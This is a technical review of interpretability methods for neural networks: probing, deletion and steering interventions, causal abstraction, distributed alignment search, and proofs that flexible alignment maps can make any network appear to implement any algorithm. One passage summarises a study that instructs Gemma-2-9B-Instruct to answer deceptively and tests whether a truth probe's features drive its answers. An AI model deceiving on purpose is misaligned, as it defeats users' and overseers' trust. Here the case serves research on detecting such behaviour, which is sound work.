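Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. This is weak evidence, because they tested only six properties and the accuracies aren't comparable. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy in the table, but always guessing the most common label would get within 8 points of it. The phrase boundaries are a clearer example of decodable information that the model barely uses.

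This example covers only words that BERT can see, and BERT hardly needs information about where phrases begin to reproduce those. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting the two phrase properties lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. Deleting the properties from the middle layers had a larger effect than deleting them from the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage and only carry them along afterwards.

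Probing and deletion also gave different results about which layers matter for part of speech. When the word was hidden, deleting part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes decoded it accurately only towards the end of the network. When the word was visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but deletion had its largest effect at layer 11.

The errors BERT made after the deletion are some evidence that the method removed information about parts of speech, since a model without that information would make similar errors. When the word to be predicted was hidden, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

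### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have had much the same argument about brains. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that decoding information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

They reconstruct the argument for the dictum as follows. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, some later part of the brain must be able to decode it. Later neurons probably do so by taking something like a weighted sum of their inputs. A linear classifier also takes a weighted sum, so it can stand in for the brain's decoder, and whatever it decodes is available to the brain. Yetman's argument for small linear probes has the same form.

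Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. Researchers already distrust non-linear decoders because these can extract information that the brain couldn't, and Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too. A trained classifier uses any combination of measurements that separates the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses that combination. For example, most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, do. But in one brain-scanning experiment, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, so choosing the area with the best decoding would pick the wrong one.

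Part of this argument doesn't apply to artificial networks. A brain scanner averages over many neurons in each small cube of tissue, and the V1 result may come from a bias in how those averages vary across the cortex. Scans can also miss information. In monkeys, recordings from single neurons showed that certain areas strongly represent the identity of faces, but classifiers couldn't decode identity from scans of the same areas. Researchers can copy a network's activations exactly, so these measurement problems disappear. But a classifier can still decode information that the network doesn't use, as BERT's phrase boundaries show.

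An obvious way to improve the decoding test is to check whether decoding predicts behaviour. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects, and classifiers could decode the shape from two visual areas. Decoding worked better when the person answered correctly in only one of those areas. Ritchie and colleagues consider this kind of evidence useful but insufficient, because an area can hold information that correlates with what the brain uses but is not itself in a format the brain can use.

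Ritchie and colleagues propose using a psychological model to link the structure of neural activity to behaviour. Signal detection theory, for example, predicts that people should decide faster about items that lie further from the boundary between two categories. Experimenters found that a brain state's distance from a classifier's boundary did predict how fast people responded. This test is harder to pass by luck, since the arrangement of the states has to match behaviour as well as the labels. Ritchie and colleagues consider the approach promising but say it doesn't settle what the brain represents. An unused copy of a variable would pass the test as easily as the copy that drives behaviour. Researchers can address this problem more directly in artificial networks, because they can change one copy and observe the effect.

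### How erasure and steering go wrong

Changing a network's internal state gives better evidence that it uses a quantity than decoding the quantity from that state, but it can still produce false positives and false negatives. A method that deletes only linear information, for example, may leave the quantity recoverable. Suppose a network stores (a, b, Z), where Z = a XOR b, and outputs Z. Amnesic probing deletes the third entry, which leaves no linearly usable information about Z, but a later layer could still compute Z from a and b. If it did, the output wouldn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use Z.

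BERT's later layers also rebuilt most of the deleted information when Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Redundant copies can also hide the fact that a network uses a variable. If a network stores Z twice and outputs 1 when either copy is 1, setting one copy to 0 never changes the output, so testing the copies one at a time would lead to the mistaken conclusion that neither matters.

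Deletion can also remove information other than the target. In the experiment on dependency labels, it left only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the deletion must have removed other information. With the word hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after deleting either dependency labels or random directions, so that comparison can't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

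Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score an intervention on both kinds of failure. Completeness C measures how fully it changed the property it targeted. Selectivity S, which has nothing to do with control tasks here, measures how far it left another property alone. To compute S, they compare a probe's probabilities for the other property before and after the intervention. If δ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities and m is the largest distance possible, then

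$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta}{m}, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

The reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either is low. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45, below the ordinary average of 0.6. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability (2024)* describes the trade-off behind this choice. Non-linear methods may change a property more completely but also do more damage elsewhere, and then nobody can tell which change affected the output.

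These scores are more useful for rejecting bad interventions than for certifying good ones, because they come from probes. An intervention can change everything the probe reads but miss a separate copy of the property that the network uses, and it can damage other properties for which nobody trained a probe. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its own method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. This shows full control over the validation probes' outputs, which is weaker than full control over the property itself.

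An intervention may also put the network into a state that no input would produce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, ran into this problem. They studied models trained on images and text, and asked whether these models use what they learned from images when a question contains only text. For each model they computed a direction v, the average state for text minus the average state for images, scaled to length 1. They then removed some or all of each state's component along v:

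$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h^{\top}v)\,v$$

In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, about half of the squared length of a typical state lay along one such direction. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average state, the share was between 0.4% and 3.2%. Most of what the intervention removed was therefore an offset that is the same for all inputs and carries no information about any of them. Later layers had always received this offset before the intervention. Zhang and colleagues removed only half of the component in BAGEL, because removing 70% also hurt performance too much on the tasks they used as controls. Replacing the component with its average value would have deleted the same information but kept the offset.

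Adding information, usually called steering, carries the same risk. In Chameleon-7B, another of their models, deleting the direction at one layer cut accuracy on a navigation task by 13.2 points in one run. Adding a small amount of it back at the next layer recovered 8.0 points, but adding twice as much reduced accuracy to zero. Random directions recovered 6.8 points on average, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the recovery isn't specific to their direction. Some directions can also steer behaviour through routes that the network doesn't normally use.

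### Decodability and effect by layer

The most striking contrast in the study is in Chameleon-7B. In the navigation task, the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the start. In the comparison task, it evaluates logical expressions such as "not True and False". Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe at each of the model's 32 layers to tell which task a question came from. They also deleted the image-text direction at individual layers.

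| Layer (counting from 0) | Probe accuracy | Change in navigation accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | a drop of at most 6.0 points |
| 5 | 100% | −27.6 points |
| 6 | 100% | −20.8 points |
| 7 | 100% | −21.2 points |
| 20 (separate run) | 100% | +0.8 points |

Deletion at layer 5 raised accuracy on the logical expressions by 5.6 points, so it hadn't simply broken the model. In a related test on layers 0 to 7, removing any of 20 random directions had a less selective effect, even when the removed components were equally large.

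However, the two columns concern different quantities. The probe only had to recognise the vocabulary of the questions ("left" and "forward" against "True" and "False"), so its perfect accuracy at every layer is unsurprising. The model does not need to represent that distinction to answer either kind of question. The drop is also hard to interpret. Deletion lowered Chameleon-7B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 42% to about 14%, but a model that had lost the information about its position and still gave valid answers would score around 50%. Much of the drop may therefore come from missing or malformed answers.

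Zhang and colleagues ran a better probe on navigation questions alone. They computed the true path for each question and tested whether a linear probe could decode if it ended ahead of the start or behind it. Across ten model configurations, the probes scored between 83% and 90%, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. The probe scored 90% on Emu3, although Emu3 answered only 12 to 18% of the navigation questions correctly. They conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. But this probe covered only paths that ended ahead of the start or behind it, for which the right answer is always "no". A probe for the distance from the start, which is closer to what the questions are about, scored 76%. Emu3 probably also has some trouble with the format of its answers, since it scored far below 50% on yes-or-no questions.

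In two other models in the study, how well a direction identified the task did not predict the effect of deleting it. In the part of BAGEL that interprets images, a state's position along the image-text direction identified the task 73% of the time, clearly better than most random directions, but deleting the direction did no selective harm to spatial questions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the position along the corresponding direction identified the task only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet deleting it at a single layer cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 76 points and left a set of logic puzzles unharmed. These results show that a probe's score is a poor way to choose where to intervene. They don't show whether a model uses a particular spatial fact, because the probes again measured which task a question came from.

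Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively, with "True" or "False", and studied its state at layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a learned list of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. The table shows how often deleting features changed the model's answer.

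| What they deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The title suggests a cleaner split than these results support, since the probe's own direction had the largest effect in the table. The results instead contradict the assumption that the features most aligned with a probe are the ones the model uses. The comparison also favours the 16 features from both lists, because one list ranked features by their influence on the same output that the experiment measured. That advantage can't fully explain the result, since the top features from that list alone changed only 5.4% of answers. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

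Tiwari and colleagues also checked which way the answers changed when they deleted the 16 features from both lists. Across 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affected the output, but they seem more likely to control a bias towards the word "True" than a judgement about whether each statement was true.

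## What does causal abstraction test that probing does not?

Deleting or adding information can show that a state affects a network's output, but researchers using these methods rarely predict what the new output should be. Causal abstraction requires a more exact prediction, which a researcher gets by writing down a simple algorithm that contains Z. The researcher then gives Z the same new value in both the algorithm and the network and checks whether their outputs agree.

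### Causal models and abstraction

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Input variables depend on no others in the model, output variables affect no others, and inner variables lie between them. To intervene on a variable, we fix its value instead of computing it from its rule, then run the later rules as usual. Short programs and neural networks are both causal models, and a network's variables are its neurons.

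Suppose we think that a network N carries out a simple algorithm A. We first need an alignment, which assigns a separate part of the network to each variable of the algorithm and states which values of that part count as which values of the variable. Some neurons may remain unassigned. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general version of this condition, which in this report's notation is

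$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation has to hold for every intervention that has a match. Intervening on the inner variables makes the test stricter. If we changed only the inputs, any network that gave the right outputs could pass, however it computed them.

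### Interchange interventions

Researchers can't try every possible value of every neuron, so they usually use new values that the network itself produces. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source.

1. Run the network on the source and record the value of the part aligned with Z.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace that part's value with the recorded one.
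3. Let the rest of the network run and note its output.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, taking Z from the source and everything else from the base.
5. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the outputs match. If X is the set of inputs and H(s) is the value of H when the network processes s, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s\in X}\mathbb{1}\left[N_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(b) = A_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\right]$$

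The bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. When there are many inputs, researchers estimate the average from a sample of pairs.

A network can give the correct output for every input and still have an IIA below 1. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p AND q". The algorithm it is compared with stores p in one variable and q in another, but each neuron also responds slightly to the other input. Suppose we take the first neuron's value from the input (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1). The output should be 1, but the two values add up to 0.95, just below the network's threshold of 1. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the IIA is 81.25%. One training step on such a swap corrected all six.

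### Sixteen swaps in the two-bit example

Suppose the algorithm computes Z = a XOR b, where a and b are bits, and outputs Z. Two networks give the same outputs as this algorithm. One stores C2 = (a, a XOR b) and outputs the second entry. The other stores C1 = (a, b) and outputs |b − a|, which equals a XOR b. In each network, we align Z with the second entry of the stored pair.

There are four possible bases and four possible sources, which makes 16 ordered pairs. The table gives the output after each swap.

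| | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, any base | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| C2, any base | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 of 16 |
| C1, base (0, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 8 |
| C1, base (1, 0) or (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 8 |

Swapping C2 brings in the source's value of Z, which the network outputs. Swapping C1 brings in only the source's b, which the network compares with the base's a. The output is right only when the base and the source have the same a, so the IIA is 50%.

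A linear probe also separates these two codes, but it can't distinguish a used copy of Z from an unused one. Suppose the C2 network has a third entry that also equals Z but has an output weight of zero. Swapping it leaves the output at the base's value of Z, which is correct for the 8 pairs in which the base and source have the same Z, so its IIA is also 50%. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues therefore calculated success rates only from swaps that should change the output. The unused copy fails all 8 such swaps here, the second entry of C1 passes 4, and the second entry of C2 passes all 8.

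The same paper compared swaps with probes in a BERT model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could decode the relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps worked at only a few. Subtracting control-task accuracy didn't change the pattern for probes.

Swapping too much makes the test uninformative. If we swap both entries of C1, the output always matches the algorithm's, because the network then computes it from the source input alone.

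### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so that no group of neurons holds it alone. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such variables. Its alignment map is a rotation, which describes the same state with new axes.

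The C1 network shows why this helps. Rotating its axes by 45 degrees gives coordinates proportional to a + b and b − a. Swapping only the second coordinate replaces b − a with the source's value, and because the output layer computes its absolute value, all 16 swaps now match. A linear probe still can't read Z from this state.

The result also depends on how the output layer uses the state. If that layer computed XOR as a + b − 2ab, the network's outputs for the four inputs would not change, but 8 of the 16 rotated swaps would give 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. A probe would give the same result on both networks, because their states are identical.

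In a real network, the researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k, and DAS learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular and of length 1. The swap replaces the base's state within the subspace that those columns span:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + R\,(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b)$$

The rest of the network then runs on the new state. The training loss measures how far the network's output is from the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and gradient descent reduces this loss by adjusting R while the network's weights stay fixed. DAS therefore learns from the outputs that the network should give if the subspace plays Z's role, rather than from the values of Z as a probe does.

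### Same or different, twice

The first test of DAS used hierarchical equality, a task from research on reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z), and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on this task, using a random vector for each object, and it answered perfectly even for objects it hadn't seen.

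They compared three algorithms that solve the same task with different intermediate variables. The table gives the highest IIA in the network's first layer, and guessing would score about 0.5. The last column gives the IIA for the better of two alignments that used groups of neurons without rotation.

| Inner variables | DAS | Groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x, and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.73 |
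| Whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object w is | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Without the rotation, a researcher might have concluded that the network doesn't compute the two equalities. By the third layer, DAS couldn't find them either, presumably because the network had already combined them into an answer. These scores are somewhat inflated, because they come from the pairs used to train the rotation and each is the best of three runs.

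A subspace that appears to hold "w = x" might hold w and x separately, with later layers comparing them. To check, Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the subspace and tried to swap only the identity of w. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.5, so the subspace seems to hold the relation itself.

The same check gave a different result for BERT. The researchers had trained it on pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and their algorithm had a variable for whether one word implied the other. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9. But the second rotation could swap the identity of a single word inside that subspace, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace therefore stored the two words rather than the relation between them, and swapping it was much like swapping both entries of C1. So a perfect IIA doesn't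 show whether a network has already computed a variable or only stored what it needs to compute it.

### Prices and months

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. They asked the model to say "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They then tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. The table gives the highest IIA at any location searched and the approximate score for a random rotation.

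| What the algorithm computes first | Learned rotation | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two successful algorithms are compatible, since one leaves the check on the upper limit to the last step. The alignment for the lower limit also worked for new numbers. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for prices between $5.49 and $8.49, and its IIA was 0.94 for those prices and 0.95 for prices between $2.51 and $5.51. If the rotation had only fitted peculiarities of the original prices, it should have done worse on the new ones.

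Language models store the months on a circle, so a model might work out "six months after August" by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested this idea with DAS in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS could swap the starting month and the number of months with an IIA above 95% just before a step in layer 18. Immediately after that step, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and DAS could now swap the answer. The model therefore seemed to combine its two inputs at that step, but probes found no circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

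Swapping states between two month questions couldn't show whether the model moved around a circle or added ordinary numbers, because both methods give the same month. Feucht and colleagues therefore copied the state from a month question into a plain addition problem. If the model had added 6 and 8 to reach February, the output should be 14. The model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting outputs that were 100 too high (114 instead of 14), and it never gave a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the copied state produced the correct sum in 63% of swaps, so the model often had the right sum but failed to turn it into a month.

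DAS can also fail to find a variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in column addition in two versions of a language model. On new problems, the IIA was 1.6% for one version and 12.5% for the other. It was also below 10% on the problems used to select the intervention, so overfitting alone can't explain the failure. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't prove that a variable is absent. The network may store it in a form that no rotation isolates, or may use an algorithm that nobody has thought to test.

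### Can a causal role give a variable its content?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a variable's place in a causal model can be enough to say what it represents. They return to hierarchical equality, with two shapes as one pair and two faces as the other. The algorithm's variable B is 1 if the faces have the same expression and 0 otherwise.

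They apply Harding's three criteria to B. B carries information about whether the expressions match, because the algorithm computes it from the two faces. The algorithm uses that information, because the answer depends on B. B can also misrepresent the faces, because setting it to 0 while both are smiling makes the answer wrong. If the algorithm is an abstraction of a network, the part of the network aligned with B inherits this content.

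A probe shows that a state correlates with Z, and a deletion shows that the state affects the output, but the two findings may concern different aspects of the state. This is a good reason to test information and use together, which causal abstraction does by swapping in the state from an input with a different value of Z. A successful swap shows that the difference between the two states also changes the answer.

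However, the argument assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, as Geiger, Harding and Icard say. The causal model specifies that B is 1 when its two inputs are the same, but not that those inputs are about faces. In the two-bit example, a and b could record whether each of two coins landed heads or whether each of two doors is open. Z would mean "the coins differ" in the first case and "exactly one door is open" in the second, but the IIA would be the same in both.

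Saying that a network has made an error also requires an assumption about which algorithm it follows. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. We could say that it follows the simple algorithm and sometimes misrepresents the faces, or that it correctly follows a more complicated algorithm with an exception for that pair. The second description fits the network better, but under it the network makes no error. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might prefer the simple algorithm for reasons independent of IIA, either because it is more useful for prediction or because a larger system treats the odd answer as a mistake and corrects it.

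They also accept that, with no limit on the alignment map, almost any network that solves a task would count as implementing every algorithm for it. They keep this permissive definition of implementation but say that a good explanation should also predict what the system does with new inputs. For example, a child who has learned to compare sameness in general should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. The Alpaca alignment also worked with new prices, which is modest evidence that it generalizes in this way.

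### Choosing the algorithm and the inputs

The main advantage of causal abstraction over probing is that it requires the researcher to commit to a hypothesis about both what sets a variable and what the variable does. If two source inputs give Z the same value, swapping in the state from either one must have the same effect, however much the inputs otherwise differ, and it must be the effect the algorithm gives when Z has that value. A state that only correlates with Z, or only disturbs the output, should fail some of these swaps.

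Causal abstraction requires someone to write the algorithm first. This is easy for checking whether a price falls within a range, and possible for answering a true-or-false question. In the second case, the algorithm "judge the statement, then report the judgement" implies that swapping in the judgement of a false statement should change the answer from "True" to "False". Writing the algorithm is much harder for an essay or a long conversation, because we would have to say in advance how a swap should change the text.

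The inputs also have to distinguish the hypothesis from its alternatives. If every source in the two-bit example had the same a as its base, swapping the second entry of C1 would match the algorithm all 8 times, and we would wrongly conclude that this entry plays the role of Z. Testing every pair avoids this, but 1,000 inputs make a million ordered pairs. If we test only a sample, we have to know which differences between inputs matter, and for a property such as truth we may not know that before we run the test.

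## Can a causal abstraction test be passed by a network that lacks the variable?

An interchange intervention tests a network and an alignment map together, and a flexible enough map can supply a variable that the network hasn't computed. Suppose a layer in the two-bit example stores only C1 = (a, b), and the network computes Z = a XOR b in a later layer and outputs it. We align Z with the second coordinate of this map:

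$$\phi(a,b)=\begin{cases}(a,\;b) & \text{if } a<\tfrac12\\ (a,\;1-b) & \text{if } a\ge\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

The map is its own inverse, and on the four inputs it gives (a, a XOR b). To swap, we map both states, replace the base's second coordinate with the source's, and map the result back. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), the mapped states are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The swap gives (1, 0), which maps back to (1, 1). The later layer then computes 1 XOR 1 = 0, which is the source's value of Z.

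Every other pair works in the same way. If the base's first bit is a and the source's value of Z is z, the state after the swap is (a, a XOR z), and a XOR (a XOR z) = z. All 16 swaps match the algorithm, so the layer passes the test for Z even though it hasn't compared the two bits. The map compares them, and the inverse map undoes the comparison before the later layers run.

A rotation of C1 also passed all 16 swaps when the output layer computed |b − a|, but only 8 when it computed a + b − 2ab. The non-linear map passes with either formula, because each swapped state is one of the four that the network produces without a swap.

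An unrestricted map can make a network pass the test even for a variable that it never computes at any layer. One could defend the result for Z, because C1 determines Z and the network later computes it.

### Any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves under five assumptions that if the alignment map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

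1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. Every layer is injective, which is almost always true of transformers.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that would make the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
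5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention succeed, including those that swap several variables at once.

The two-bit example shows the idea of the proof. A different algorithm for XOR first computes W = a AND b, then outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and W is 0. Our network stores C1 and outputs 1 whenever |b − a| > 1/2, so it never computes AND. We can still build a map that aligns W with the C1 layer.

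1. Number the four inputs from 1 to 4 and map the state for input i to the point (i, i). Either coordinate now identifies the input.
2. Align W with the first coordinate. Swapping it from source j into base i gives the point (j, i). No input produces this point unless i = j, so the swaps create 12 new points.
3. Work out the algorithm's answer for each new point. For example, if the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), W becomes 1 and the answer is 0.
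4. Let the inverse map send each new point to an unused state for which the network gives that answer. The state (0.3, 0.3) would do for this example, because its entries are equal.

We can define the map everywhere else so that it stays invertible. The network's output then matches the algorithm's on all 16 swaps, although the map is only a lookup table for the algorithm's answers.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Inputs and swaps can produce only countably many states. By the third assumption and the continuity of the network, each answer has a region of uncountably many states that lead to it, so an unused state is always available.

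Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, because building the map requires complete knowledge of the network's states and later layers. They also caution that proving a map exists doesn't guarantee that it can be learned from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They investigated both issues experimentally.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can learn non-linear maps. They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. The alignment for the two equalities again became much worse in the third layer with a rotation, but IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers with the non-linear map. The earlier conclusion that the equalities are hard to find by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map.

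In networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% on new inputs, where guessing would give about 50%. As the networks were trained, simpler maps reached higher scores too.

One algorithm, whose only inner variable was the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This seems to conflict with the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues looked for an assumption that had failed. No two of 1,280,000 sampled inputs produced the same state, so the injectivity assumption probably held. But the map's IIA stayed below 0.55 even on its own training data. When they cut the training set from 1,280,000 swaps to 1,000, its IIA on those swaps rose above 0.99. They conclude that the map was probably too small to fit the complicated function the theorem requires.

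The network's geometry may explain why this variable was harder than the others. In the first layer, the closest states with the same two equalities were about 20 times closer together than the closest states with different ones, compared with about 2 times in the raw inputs. Training had apparently pushed together states that differed only in which objects they contained, making them hard to separate with a map of limited size. The low score therefore reflects a property of the network, but a larger map might have raised it.

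The more striking results came from language models. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to choose Juana. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for this task whose inner variable records whether the names, including the answer, follow the order ABAB or ABBA. The answer is the second name if the order is ABAB and the first if it is ABBA. They tested the algorithm on four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

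Only the two larger models ever learned the task, yet models of all four sizes aligned perfectly with the algorithm when their weights were random. After training, the 31M and 70M models aligned less well than they had with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the states of these small models point in similar directions, which makes the information harder for the map to separate.

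The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases, but its construction suggests how they are possible. A swap between two different sentences creates a mixture that neither sentence produces, and a map can send that mixture to a state with the right answer, even if the model would get both sentences wrong.

The 410M model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA before training began and at every stage afterwards, so its IIA couldn't be used to tell when the model had learned anything. A linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

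### The non-linear representation dilemma

That contrast seems to favour linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the linear map, too, had learned part of the task.

Sutter and colleagues describe a non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if we allow any map, every network passes for every algorithm. Between these extremes, we have no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) justifies. Researchers who use probes face the same choice about how complex a probe to allow, and they never settled it. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, with linear maps for features that we have independent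 reason to think are linear.

### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

A network that lacks the variable can pass the test even when only linear maps are allowed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network into a "parasite feature" that passes for a single variable. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output when a researcher changes it.

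In their first example, a language model correctly makes English verbs agree with the subject's number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not its gender. One neuron is then added that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing weights, so it never affects the model's output. An alignment map can nevertheless make the neuron appear to control the verb.

To see how, let u be the value of the gender neuron and v the model's position along the direction that controls the verb. The model outputs "is" if v is negative and "are" if it is positive. All subjects in the test are singular, with v = −1. Take the linear map

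$$\phi(u,v) = (u,\; v-u)$$

and align gender with the first coordinate. A sentence about a man has the state (−1, −1), which maps to (−1, 0). Swapping in the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman gives (1, 0), and mapping back gives (1, 1). Now v is positive and the model outputs "are".

For any linear map and a swap of one coordinate, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w$$

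where r is the first row of the map's matrix and w is the first column of its inverse. The swap measures the difference between the source and the base along r, then moves the base along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. In other linear maps they can differ, so the swap can measure gender and change number.

A rotation can do the same thing less efficiently by using a direction halfway between the two. In the example, a 45-degree rotation would raise v by half the difference in u, from −1 to 0, exactly on the boundary. If the gender neuron's values were −3 and 3, the rotation would raise v to 2 and the verb would change.

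### When a parasite feature exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions. First, the network needs a steering direction, along which the output takes one value above a threshold t and the other below −t. Second, it needs a discriminating direction, along which one group of inputs lies above a threshold d and the other below −d. Third, the two directions must not be parallel, and the states must satisfy

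$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{m+t}{2d}$$

Here m is the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction, and the gap is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference within either group along the discriminating direction.

The inequality ensures that the map can amplify differences by a suitable factor. Two inputs from different groups differ by more than 2d, so a factor of (m + t)/2d is enough to carry any state past the opposite threshold. The same factor multiplies differences within a group, which must stay small enough not to carry a state across the threshold. A second theorem covers rotations. Because they can't amplify differences, it requires the groups to be well separated already, with d greater than m + t. It also limits how much each group may spread.

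The proof shows that a swap within a group leaves the output unchanged. This matches the algorithm only if the network already gave the algorithm's answer, which the proof seems to need as an extra assumption. The assumption fails in the grammar example, where the model still outputs "is" after a swap between two sentences about women, although the algorithm requires "are". One of the four combinations of genders therefore fails, and the IIA is 75% if half the subjects are women. The experiment avoided this problem by counting "no change" as the correct result for such pairs.

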